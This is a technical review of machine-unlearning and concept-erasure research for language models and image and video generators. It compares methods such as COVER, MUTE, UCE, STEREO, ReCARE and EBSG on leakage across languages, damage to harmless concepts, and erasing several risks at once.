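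A large margin means that the model matches a sentence to its translation and doesn't confuse it with a different sentence. Averaging over the examples gives a score M(s→t) for each pair. A set of source languages S then covers a target language as well as its best member does:

coverage of t = the largest M(s→t) for any s in S

The simple version of COVER picks the set of languages with the highest average coverage, which may not be the languages with the best individual scores. Suppose languages A, B and C have margins of (0.5, 0.1), (0.45, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4) for two target languages. A and B have the highest averages, but both have low margins for the second target, so together they cover the targets by only 0.5 and 0.1. A and C cover them by 0.5 and 0.4.

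The full version uses six statistics of this kind and learns how to weight them from earlier erasures. Its training data came from 180 combinations of model and source languages, each run five times. A developer could do this training once and reuse the result for many later erasures, but the extra training often changed nothing. In tests on new TOFU facts, the full version picked the same languages as the simple one for both Aya and Qwen.

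Those tests used groups of six languages. COVER chose three for the erasure, and the researchers measured the knowledge left in the other three. COVER's choices left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less knowledge than the average of all 20 possible sets of three. These reductions are useful, but much of the knowledge remained. In the best case, the share left was about 29 per cent instead of 39, and in the worst, 45 instead of 49. For one set of facts in Llama, reusing the languages that had worked best in an earlier erasure did clearly better than COVER.

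The gains were smaller still on real text. The researchers trained models on 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages, then erased some of the documents. When prompts began at the start of a document, COVER reduced the remaining knowledge by 6.1 per cent for Aya and 2.6 per cent for Qwen.

MUTE also used three languages, but it lowered accuracy in the others to about 1 per cent. The difference may come largely from when training stopped. Skow and colleagues stopped once the model had nearly reached the level of one that never knew the facts. MUTE continued well past that level, and training that far in three languages could easily lower accuracy in the rest. None of these studies combined MUTE's choice of layer with COVER's choice of languages under the same stopping rule.

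### Three languages or all of them?

The obvious alternative is to translate the forget set into every language. Skow and colleagues compared this with smaller budgets in their groups of six, averaging the results over nine models. "Full leakage" is the share of written answers that revealed the whole erased fact. The last column shows the average drop in the probability of correct answers about facts the model should keep.

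| Languages used for the erasure | Full leakage | Gibberish | Loss on kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Erasing in all six languages led to the least leakage. It produced more gibberish than erasing in three, but harmed the kept facts no more than erasing in English alone. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge could well accept four points more gibberish for six points less leakage. The researchers picked the best three languages after seeing the results, so COVER's choice would probably do somewhat worse than those three.

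The amount of translation work is a stronger argument for a small language budget. A forget set of 400 question-and-answer pairs would grow to 1,200 pairs in three languages but 69,600 in all 174. COVER needs translations too, because it compares harmless examples in every candidate language. But a developer can reuse those translations for each new erasure and share them freely, whereas a translated collection of hazardous documents would itself be dangerous.

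Some languages would be left out in either case. A language model translated the benchmark, and when the researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English, the process failed for more than half of the question pairs in 19 languages. Four languages, including Fon and Chokwe, scored poorly on several checks, so the researchers excluded them from training. Poor translations also make it harder to measure leakage in those languages. COVER could in principle choose three languages to cover the other 171, but in the tests it had to cover only three to five.

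### When a model only seems to have forgotten

A multilingual model can also appear to forget by answering in the wrong language. If someone asks in Korean where an author was born and the erased model gives the right city in English, a score based on the Korean reference answer will count the fact as forgotten, even though the user still received it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, which examines erasure carried out only in English.

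Skow and colleagues guard against this by having a language model judge the answers. The judge counts a disclosed fact in any language and separately flags answers in the wrong one. After erasure in the languages that COVER selected, it flagged between 6.5 and 12.9 per cent of answers as being in the wrong language, depending on the model. A variant that gave some source languages more weight reduced full leakage from Llama from 31.8 to 26.3 per cent. But the share of answers entirely in the requested language also fell, from 83 to 67 per cent, and gibberish rose from 6 to 18 per cent. Much of the reduction in leakage may have come from the model becoming worse at answering anything.

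The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of 192 facts, it agreed with a human rater 82 per cent of the time and reported partial or full disclosure 11 percentage points less often than the human did. Actual leakage may therefore be higher than the published figures.

Scoring each language separately can hide another kind of failure, in which different facts survive in different languages. Suppose that a developer erases 100 facts and the model can still state 20 of them in each of five languages. If they are the same 20 every time, a user who tries all five languages can recover only those 20. If a different 20 survive in each language, the user can recover all 100. The average is 20 per cent in both cases. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Knowledge Beyond Language* with two scores, KSS and KPS, which are meant to capture knowledge spread over several languages.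 The worst-language figures from Skow and colleagues help too, but they can't show whether the same facts survive in different languages.

### Hazardous knowledge and image generators

These studies did not test UNLEARN, MUTE or COVER on hazardous knowledge. High-school chemistry comes closest, but MUTE trained and tested on the same questions, translated into three languages. Erasing 203 listed questions is much easier than erasing a field when the developer has only a sample of its facts. The other two studies used invented authors, short stories, biographies and news documents.

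All three studies also worked only with language models. In an image generator, MUTE's measurements could be applied to the layers of a multilingual text encoder, and COVER's margins could show which translated prompts the encoder treats as equivalent. Only the generated pictures, however, would show whether the erased concept comes back.

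## Why does erasing one concept damage harmless ones?

A network uses many of the same features to draw horses and donkeys, such as those for four legs and a long face, because training doesn't make it store them separately for each animal. This overlap between internal representations is called entanglement. An edit that disturbs the shared features to erase horses also affects donkeys, just as UCE's edit in the two-dimensional example moved a harmless vector that overlapped with the target's.

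### A lower limit on the damage

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, set out to prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. They pick one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and average the layer's output over the picture, so that each prompt gives a single vector. The vectors from all the prompts that produce a horse form the horse's region. After thickening every region by a small radius, they define the entanglement coefficient as

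κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts share) / (volume of the target's region)

If κ is 0, the target has its region to itself. If κ is 1, other concepts occupy all of it.

Two more numbers describe the edited model. The first, ε, is an upper limit on the probability that any prompt still produces the target. The second, γ, is an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations of harmless prompts on average. The theorem is

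γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where L limits how sharply pictures depend on activations. Moving an activation by a distance d changes the probability that a concept appears by at most L·d.

The proof first bounds how far the edit moves activations in the horse's region. Prompts in that region produced a horse before the edit and do so with probability at most ε afterwards. For the probability to fall by at least 1 − ε, each activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The activations of harmless prompts in the shared part of the region move at least as far. If a fraction κ of harmless prompts lies there, the average movement across all harmless prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

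Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts. If ε is 0.05, every horse prompt would have to move by about 5.5 units. The average harmless prompt would then move by at least 4.4 units if κ is 0.81, or 1.5 units if κ is 0.27.

The last step of the proof is the weakest, because κ is a share of the target's region, while the damage is an average over harmless prompts. Suppose a model knows 100 other concepts, each with a region as large as the horse's, and together they occupy 80 per cent of the horse's region. Then κ is 0.8. But if the other regions don't overlap each other and activations are spread evenly through them, fewer than one harmless prompt in 100 would land in the space they share with the horse. The proof assumes that at least 80 in 100 would. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that it holds when activations are spread evenly through each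 region, but this example shows that it can fail even then. The argument works better for close neighbours, since a large share of prompts about ponies and donkeys may well fall in the shared space.

The theorem also applies only to activations. L limits how much a given movement in activations can change a picture, but it sets no minimum, so an edit could move the donkey's activations by the required distance and the model could still produce a good picture of a donkey. Only experiments can show whether harmless pictures get worse.

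### Does κ predict the damage?

A developer can estimate κ before erasing anything. Wang and colleagues ran 50 prompts for each concept through Stable Diffusion v1.4, changing only the concept's name. They compared each target with ten plausible neighbours and kept the closest. They estimated κ as the share of the target's activations that lie about as close to one of the neighbour's activations as the target's activations typically lie to each other.

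They then erased five targets with thirteen methods. The table shows the results for STEREO, one of the adversarially trained methods. "Accuracy kept" is how often a classifier recognised the neighbours after erasure, as a share of the original rate.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours | Accuracy kept | Movement of neighbours' activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0% | 75.9 |
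| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6% | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7% | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8% | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8% | 257.0 |

Retained accuracy falls steadily as κ rises. The theorem itself concerns how far activations move, and this movement is roughly proportional to κ, although the cat's neighbours moved slightly more than the horse's. But four of the five targets have similar values of κ, so the evidence for proportionality depends on the fifth, the castle. The castle's estimated κ is also unstable, rising from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at an earlier denoising step.

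A bigger problem is that many of the neighbours are examples of the target. All five of the dog's neighbours are dogs. A model that had lost the concept of a dog shouldn't be able to draw a labrador, so the 1.8 per cent could be a sign of thorough erasure. The cat is a fairer case, since four of its neighbours are other species. Even if STEREO removed kittens completely, it kept on average at most about 35 per cent of the accuracy on the other four, so it damaged concepts other than the cat.

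Wang and colleagues added five more targets and tested them with four methods. Average retained accuracy on neighbouring concepts was 65.0 per cent for snakes (κ = 0.37) and 58.8 per cent for cars (κ = 0.83), a small difference given the large gap in κ. Choice of method matters much more. Over the original five targets, retained accuracy ranged from 18.0 per cent with STEREO to 88.6 per cent with UCE, though UCE erased less reliably. No method averaged both above 90 per cent on erasure and above 80 per cent on neighbouring concepts.

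κ therefore seems useful for ranking targets under one aggressive method, but not for predicting how much harm a given erasure will do. On FLUX, the researchers couldn't get a meaningful estimate, because even airplanes and teapots appeared to overlap almost completely. The damage was still concentrated near the target. ESD kept only 36 to 41 per cent of the accuracy on neighbours there, but at least 95 per cent on unrelated concepts. The experiments covered only objects, so nobody has tested the bound on nudity or violence.

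### Similar objects, artists and pairs

EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, distinguishes more clearly between what a method should erase and what it should keep. If the target is "cat", the method should also erase kittens and tabbies but keep tigers and cheetahs. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?* to test five methods on Stable Diffusion. For each concept, they took more than ten prompts, generated ten pictures from each, and had CLIP identify what was in them. The paired concepts in the table are things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. In each pair, the method erased one concept and should have kept the other.

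| Method | Erased object still recognised | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE does little harm, but the erased object still appears in two out of five pictures. The other four methods erase much more, but they lower scores on similar objects by about 20 points. Models edited to erase "koala", for example, struggled to draw a tree kangaroo.

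Erasure damages artists' styles most. Receler limits its changes to the part of the picture where the concept appears. This suits an object, such as a cat in a garden, but a painter's style covers the whole picture, so there may be no area outside it to protect. That could explain why Receler preserves similar objects about as well as ESD does, but similar artists' styles much less well.

### People who vanish with nudity

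Concepts can also become entangled because they appear in the same pictures, as nudity and people nearly always do. ESD trains the model to move away from whatever the word "nudity" adds to an empty prompt, and that presumably includes a human body.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with their CARE score in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They ask an edited model for pictures of a person and use CLIP to compare each picture with the word "person" and 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of pictures that match "person" best. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 0.97, compared with 0.89 after ESD, 0.36 after AdvUnlearn and 0.11 after STEREO. Erasing other targets also removed harmless things that appear with them, such as the stars in Van Gogh's skies and the fresh water around a tench, a kind of fish.

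Overall, the scores correlated well with human judgements (0.905). STEREO was an exception, because the judges still found people in its pictures, though degraded and barely recognisable. When SigLIP, a similar model, replaced CLIP, AdvUnlearn scored 0.80, well above the original model's 0.47, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that the ranking of methods stays the same. The loss of people after STEREO is therefore better established than the loss after AdvUnlearn, though a separate study of composition also found that AdvUnlearn did heavy damage on prompts about people.

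### Counts, colours and positions

That study, *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 17 methods, counting two versions of one method separately, and then prompted the resulting models for harmless scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog". A model that draws bananas and dogs well can still fail this prompt by swapping the colours or leaving out the dog.

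On T2I-CompBench++, a standard test of such prompts, average scores fell by 41 per cent for positions such as left and right, 29 per cent for colours and 23 per cent for counting. Much of this fall came from two methods that nearly destroyed the model. The median method lost 31 per cent on positions, 15 per cent on colours and 5 per cent on counting. The original model was also poor at positions. On GenEval, a second test, it placed objects correctly only 3.3 per cent of the time, so a fall of 38.5 per cent took it to 2.0 per cent.

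Testing with prompts that name only one object would miss most of the damage AdvUnlearn does. In GenEval, its score for single objects was slightly higher than the original model's (0.931 against 0.925), but its score for two objects fell from 0.351 to 0.199. Its colour score fell by 8 per cent in GenEval, where colour prompts name one object, and by 52 per cent in T2I-CompBench++, where they often name two. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that AdvUnlearn tends to ignore the first object in a prompt.

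The researchers also rewrote 200 prompts that produce nudity to describe the same scene without it, such as by changing "a naked man" to "a man". They then used a question-answering model to score how well the pictures matched the new prompts. AdvUnlearn scored 64.5 per cent lower than the original model, while UCE scored 1.8 per cent lower.

### Colours that move and subclasses that survive

Erasing an object from a model can cause its attributes to appear on other objects. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased objects such as couches and then asked for scenes like a blue couch and a potted plant. The original model gave the first object's attribute to the second in 35 per cent of pictures. Across six erasure methods, the rate ranged from 52 per cent for UCE to 61 per cent for SPM. In one picture of a wooden bench and a bird,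 attention for the word "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

This fits how cross-attention works, because the word "wooden" still influences the image when the bench is gone, and the bird may be the only object left for it to affect. Part of the increase may therefore occur with any successful erasure. It would be useful to compare this result with the original model's response to a prompt that mentions "wooden" but not the bench.

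Saha and colleagues also erased whole classes such as "vehicle" or "food" and then asked for members of each class, with and without attributes. For seven of the eleven classes, more than 80 per cent of the pictures still showed the erased class with every method. (The paper's text gives six classes in one place and eight in another, but the count from its table is seven.) After "vehicle" was erased, requests for cars, bicycles and the like still produced vehicles in 92 to 95 per cent of pictures, compared with 96 per cent before.

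The measured damage depends on what researchers count as part of the erased concept. If a model can still generate cars after vehicles are erased, Saha and colleagues count that as a failure, while Wang and colleagues would count it as successfully preserving a related concept. One of Wang and colleagues' best results is ESD's erasure of "snake", which removed the target from 97.9 per cent of pictures and kept 81.3 per cent of the accuracy on cobras, pythons and five other kinds of snake. A developer who wanted no snakes would call that a failure. Researchers should therefore decide what the concept includes before they choose a method.

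In the same experiments, accuracy on everything that should have stayed fell from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, with the largest losses close to the target. Erasing "blue couch" also removed blue chairs. Wang and colleagues found much less general damage, with UCE keeping 99.3 per cent of the accuracy on unrelated concepts. They tested only a few unrelated objects for each target, while Saha and colleagues used 5,056 prompts, most of which combined an object with sizes, colours and materials. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap, but neither group tested this.

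### Why average scores miss the damage

FID, the usual measure of image quality, ignores the prompts. If a model drew a donkey whenever someone asked for a zebra, and a zebra whenever someone asked for a donkey, its FID would not change as long as people asked for both equally often. The formula for FID adds a term for averages to a term for spread. The first is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the generated pictures and of real photographs. Suppose the two averages differ by 3 along one feature, which contributes 9 to the FID. If erasure ruins 1 per cent of the pictures and shifts each of them by 20, the average moves by only 0.2. The contribution rises to 10.2 if the shift is away from the photographs, but falls to 7.8 if it is towards them. Ruined pictures can therefore improve the FID.

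When Kim and colleagues tested MACE's erasure of Van Gogh, the CARE score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.05, even though the FID improved from 14.12 to 12.60. Komaei Koma and colleagues found a similar mismatch with AdvUnlearn, whose FID was only slightly worse than the original model's (18.48 against 17.87) despite the 64.5 per cent loss on rewritten prompts.

The CLIP score compares each picture with its prompt, but averaging the scores hides damage limited to a few prompts. If 1 per cent of prompts fall from 31 to 20 and the rest stay at 31, the average falls by just 0.11. Larger losses are visible in the average. After MACE erased Van Gogh, the score for ordinary captions fell from 31.4 to 28.6, but that number doesn't show that stars were among the damaged concepts.

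A model's resistance to attack can be just as misleading on its own. As Komaei Koma and colleagues point out, a model that produced only black pictures would have a perfect erasure score. Many methods also let users adjust how strongly they erase a concept, so a paper could report attack results from a strongly edited model and image quality from a weakly edited one. Kim and colleagues avoid this in the results below by measuring everything on the same models after erasing nudity. The attack in their tests learns a new text vector that brings the concept back.

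| Method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.8% | 14.12 | 31.4 | 0.97 |
| UCE | 44.6% | 14.31 | 31.2 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 61.8% | 12.70 | 29.3 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 65.5% | 15.53 | 29.3 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 19.6% | 17.83 | 29.1 | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 11.1% | 13.85 | 30.5 | 0.94 |

A model edited with MACE still generates people well but has no protection against this attack. STEREO blocks most attacks but leaves the model barely able to generate a recognisable person. ReCARE, which Kim and colleagues designed to protect harmless concepts that appear alongside the target, does well at both blocking attacks and preserving the model's ability to generate people.

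### Does protecting a list of neighbours solve the problem?

ReCARE is the best evidence that developers can avoid much of this damage. It starts from pictures of the target and uses CLIP to find the words that fit them best. It then groups these words and discards the groups most and least related to the target. The most closely related group would contain words like "naked". After another round of filtering, the remaining words form a protected vocabulary. Training keeps the model's output for these words close to the original while it erases the target. The whole process took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

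ReCARE has a CARE score of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for STEREO. It borrows STEREO's search for adversarial inputs, so its protected vocabulary probably explains much of the difference. Without filtering, this vocabulary protected some words too close to nudity, so the CARE score fell to 0.88 and attack success rose from 11 to 27 per cent.

Other protective methods also help. In Wang and colleagues' study, CPE, which trains the model to preserve non-target concepts, erased the five targets as completely as RECE did. It kept 71.9 per cent of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts, compared with 56.1 per cent for RECE. TRUST, which changes only the neurons most associated with the target, kept 76.4 per cent while erasing 94.2 per cent of targets. These gains are worthwhile, but both methods still lose about a quarter of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts.

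The effect on harmless concepts that nobody listed is much less clear. According to *CoreUnlearn* (2026), the preservation term in the usual training objective covers only the concepts chosen for it, so training could damage any other concept without a penalty.

Entanglement may still give some protection to concepts outside the retain set. If "person" and "nurse" share most of their features, preserving the first should help preserve the second. This protection presumably weakens as concepts become less closely related. Amara and colleagues kept each method's usual retain set, which for AdvUnlearn was captions of everyday scenes. Accuracy on similar artists still fell from 69.0 to 27.4 per cent, so those captions evidently did little to protect them.

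Kim and colleagues tested ReCARE on one related harmless concept for each target: people, stars and fresh water. ReCARE's vocabulary is meant to contain concepts like these, so the high scores don't show how it treats other harmless concepts. A better test would split the vocabulary in half, protect only one half during training and compare the two afterwards. For nudity, the test should also include subjects that a filter might discard as too close to the target, such as breastfeeding, classical sculpture and medical diagrams.

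Estimating κ could help a developer decide which concepts to protect, because it finds neighbours by their activations rather than their names. But Wang and colleagues chose the ten candidates for each target themselves, and the procedure can't find a neighbour that isn't among the candidates.

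## What is lost when several risks are erased at once?

A developer who publishes an image generator will probably want to erase nudity, gore, hate symbols and several other things from the same model. Benign fidelity can then fall further than it would after a single erasure, because each erasure damages concepts close to its target and the damage adds up. Each erasure can also be weaker than it would have been alone, because the edits make conflicting changes to the same weights. A study has to measure both effects, since a developer can often reduce one by accepting more of the other.

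### How the damage adds up

Suppose that seven risks each have a direction in the model's activations, all at right angles to each other. A harmless concept, perhaps a surgeon at work, has a vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each of them. After an edit removes k of the directions, the length left is

√(1 − k · 0.2²)

Removing one direction leaves 98 per cent of the vector's length, and removing all seven leaves √0.72, or 85 per cent. A developer who tested each erasure on its own would find a 2 per cent loss each time and might not expect the total of 15 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cosine similarity. At 0.1, the vector would keep 96 per cent of its length after all seven erasures, and at 0.3 only 61 per cent.

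Real risks are not at right angles. Violence and gore, for instance, both involve blood and wounds. If every pair of risk directions has a cosine of 0.5, and the harmless vector still has a cosine of 0.2 to each, removing the whole space that k directions span leaves

√(1 − k · 0.2² / (1 + 0.5 · (k − 1)))

| Risks erased | Length kept, risks at right angles | Length kept, overlapping risks |
|---|---|---|
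| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 89% | 97% |
| 7 | 85% | 96% |

When risks overlap, each added erasure removes less of a harmless concept's vector, because the first has already removed most of what the vector shares with the other risks. This holds only if the harmless concept resembles what the risks have in common. If its vector has a cosine of 0.2 to one of two overlapping risks and −0.2 to the other, erasing both leaves 92 per cent of the vector, compared with 96 per cent for two risks at right angles.

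The edit also has to remove the shared space only once. A simpler method would calculate seven corrections separately and add them, but this would subtract the shared part repeatedly. With the overlapping risks in the table, it would shift the harmless vector by 106 per cent of its length, whereas removing the space jointly shifts it by 26 per cent.

### Edits made one after another

Developers often discover risks one at a time, so they may want to add a new erasure to an already edited model. The new edit can partly undo the old one, as an example with two-number vectors shows. The original matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The first edit erases the target (1, 0) by sending it to zero. It also changes a harmless vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

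Later, the developer erases something else and puts that harmless vector in the retain set, with the original model's output as the desired value. The smallest change to the matrix that restores (0.6, 0.8) also sends (1, 0) to (0.36, 0). The old target returns at 36 per cent of its original strength because the second edit includes no constraint to keep it erased.

A joint edit can satisfy both demands. The matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1) sends the target to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. With UCE, the developer can add the new target to the old ones and solve again in seconds. With fine-tuning, adding one risk may mean repeating the training for all the earlier ones, so the developer also has to keep the forget sets for those earlier risks.

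### Five concepts in one image generator

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasure is clearly weaker when several concepts are erased together. Its method, CeFlune, first looks for the parts of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that respond to a concept. It runs the model with the concept's name and with an empty prompt, and compares how each linear module (a unit that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) responds throughout generation. It then selects the modules whose two response curves are not significantly correlated and trains only those to steer away from the concept. For parachutes, it changed six modules, about 2 per cent of the total.

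To erase five concepts at once, the researchers pooled the modules they had found for nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes, and averaged the five erasure losses at every training step. The erasure rate is the share of pictures in which a detector does not find the target. It averaged 96.2 per cent when each concept had its own edited model, but 83.9 per cent when one model was edited to erase all five. The rate for nudity fell from 94.0 to 65.0 per cent and the rate for churches from 88.0 to 67.0 per cent, while the other three stayed at 89.5 per cent or higher.

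Erasing nudity alone cut the number of pictures flagged as nude by 92 per cent, but erasing it together with other risks cut the number by only about half. The detector found nudity in 75 per cent of the original model's pictures, 6 per cent after the single edit and 35 per cent after the joint edit. It also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits, so explicit nudity is probably rarer than these figures suggest, but it scored both edited models in the same way.

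Some of this weakness may come from too little training. CeFlune's standard setting is 600 updates, and the paper doesn't mention a longer run for the joint test, so the five concepts apparently shared the same amount of training that one concept received when erased alone. If a longer run restored the rate for nudity, that would suggest a shortage of training more than a conflict between the five targets.

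The joint test measured only the strength of erasure and did not score harmless pictures. Such a score would be useful because erasing even a single concept can do serious damage. Erasing parachutes alone lowered the CLIP score for ordinary captions from 25.75 to 19.58, while erasing nudity alone left it almost unchanged at 25.83.

### Five refusal vectors in a video model

Erasure does not always weaken when a developer adds more targets. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, edited Open-Sora, an openly released video generator. For each category, they wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful element, such as a naked woman and a woman in the same sunlight. The average difference between the model's activations for the two prompts gives a refusal vector. The method refines this vector to avoid harmless concepts, then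 builds its removal into the weights. For several categories, the formula adds the corrections:

x′ = x − Σₖ λₖ (x·rₖ) rₖ

Here x is an activation, each rₖ is a refusal vector scaled to length 1, and λₖ sets the strength of the correction. The paper describes applying the vectors in sequence, which is a slightly different calculation, but neither version treats overlapping vectors as a single space to remove.

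The table compares the original model with two edited versions, one using a single refusal vector and the other using all five. "Flagged" is the share of videos that GPT-4o judged unsafe. FVD (Fréchet video distance) is the video equivalent of FID, so lower is better.

| Category | Flagged: original | One vector | Five vectors | FVD: original | One vector | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
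| Pornography | 63.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% | 183 | 192 | 210 |
| Copyright | 69.0% | 41.0% | 8.0% | 202 | 215 | 245 |
| Public figures | 33.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 213 | 234 | 240 |
| Dangerous actions | 45.5% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 221 | 273 | 579 |
| Gore | 87.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 236 | 230 | 254 |

With all five vectors, the average share of flagged videos fell from 19.1 to 10.4 per cent, so the erasures reinforced each other. But distortion, measured by FVD, also rose. Between one vector and five, it more than doubled for dangerous actions, such as a toddler climbing onto a high window ledge, and rose by an average of 9 per cent in the other four categories.

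Facchiano and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to preserve than appearance, but that can't fully explain why FVD for dangerous actions was still 250 with four vectors and reached 579 only with the fifth. Judging by the order in which categories enter the results, the fifth vector was for gore. Adding it also cut flagged copyright videos from 32 to 8 per cent, although there is no obvious reason why a gore vector would remove logos. It seems to have disturbed much more than gore, perhaps by combining badly with the other four.

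This experiment can't show how much fidelity on benign prompts fell, because the FVD scores are for prompts from the harmful categories and so measure how natural the censored videos look. The samples are also small. The percentages for dangerous actions are consistent with a set of about 55 videos. If so, the fall from 14.5 to 10.9 per cent is a difference of two videos, and the set is too small for a reliable FVD score.

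### Thirty celebrities, and a separate part for each concept

*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method for video, keeps most of each erasure separate. It first applies a UCE-style formula to all the targets jointly in Wan2.1, another open video generator. It then trains a small add-on for each concept, which takes about four hours on one graphics processor. The harmless examples for each add-on include prompts for the other erased concepts, so it learns to erase only its own. During generation, a router compares the prompt with the concepts' names and switches on only the add-ons that match.

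The study tested how the side effects grow as more objects are erased. FVD on harmless prompts, where higher is worse, was 147.3 for the original model, 151.2 with one object erased and 158.8 with ten. The first erasure added 3.9 points, and the other nine added about 0.8 each. The share of erased objects still recognised rose only from 3.1 per cent with one erased to 4.9 per cent with ten, compared with 77.8 per cent in the original model. These averages cover different objects at each stage, so some of the rise may come from objects that were harder to erase.

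When the researchers trained one shared add-on on all 16 targets of their main model, it erased objects even better, leaving 1.8 per cent recognised. But FVD rose to 729.1, which means the model had largely lost its ability to make normal videos. The base model and the targets were the same, so the damage came from how the edit combined the erasures.

In a separate test, Li, Deng and colleagues erased 30 celebrities from one model and checked whether it could still depict ten others. A face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 6.4 per cent of cases, down from 88.6, and the retained ones in 86.1 per cent, down from 90.8. When the researchers applied the refusal-vector method to the same task, the detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 60.3 per cent of cases and the retained ones in only 71.2 per cent. They give no score for erasing a single celebrity with either method,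 so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from erasing thirty at once.

FADE's results for actual risks don't all appear to come from one model. The main model erases ten kinds of object, five painters' styles and nudity. It reduced the share of frames flagged for nudity from 84 to 19 per cent. The paper also reports a fall from 68 to 16 per cent for violence and from 73 to 17 for hate, but neither is among the main model's 16 targets or in the list of router settings. FADE therefore provides evidence that a developer can erase nudity along with 15 objects and styles, but not that one model can lose nudity, violence and hate together. It gives no result for erasing nudity alone, so readers can't tell whether nudity erasure suffers when other concepts are erased too, as it did with CeFlune.

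### Seven risks at once

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested more categories of risk than any of these studies. They suppressed seven harmful categories from I2P (sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, harassment and hate) in Stable Diffusion v1.4, first separately and then together. Their method, EBSG, steers the image during generation without changing the weights, as do Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE. UCE and RECE edit the weights.

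A vision-language model classified each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant. The safety rate in the table is the share of pictures classified as safe or partly unsafe. The original model's safety rate averaged 35.0 per cent and was 15.0 per cent on shocking content.

| Method | Average, one category at a time | Average, all seven together | Shocking, alone | Shocking, with the other six |
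|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33.8% | 35.2% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| RECE | 37.6% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 39.5% | 44.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 25.0% |
| EBSG | 73.6% | 73.1% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

An irrelevant picture, such as one that has collapsed into noise, lowers the safety rate just as an unsafe one does, so a lower score can reflect weaker erasure, damaged pictures, or both. Kil and colleagues attribute SAFREE's fall from 54.5 to 41.9 mostly to collapsed pictures rather than to the return of harmful content. This fits the way SAFREE works, because erasing seven categories enlarges the unsafe space that it moves prompts out of, much as in the surgeon example. The effect was uneven across categories, with shocking content alone accounting for nearly two thirds of the fall.

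EBSG avoids repeated corrections. The developer gives it examples of each risk, sorted into families such as "naked body" and "sexual acts", each paired with a safe alternative such as "clothed person". EBSG intervenes only after the unfinished picture starts to move towards a risk. It then matches each affected region to the closest family and steers it towards the safe alternative. Each region receives at most one family's correction per step, however many risks the developer lists.

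EBSG lost half a point on average, but some categories changed much more. The rate for sexual content fell from 98.3 to 88.3 per cent and the rate for hate from 66.7 to 58.3, while illegal activity rose from 46.7 to 65.0 and self-harm from 58.3 to 66.7. Kil and colleagues suggest that suppressing one risk helps suppress another when they overlap, for example when a violent scene also shows self-harm. Each category had only 60 prompts, so a ten-point change represents six pictures. Even so, a developer who cares most about sexual content would find joint suppression noticeably worse than the average suggests.

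UCE appears to lose nothing in the joint test because it had almost no protection to lose. Its scores are close to the original model's in both columns. RECE was slightly better than the original model on average when it erased one category at a time and worse when it erased all seven at once.

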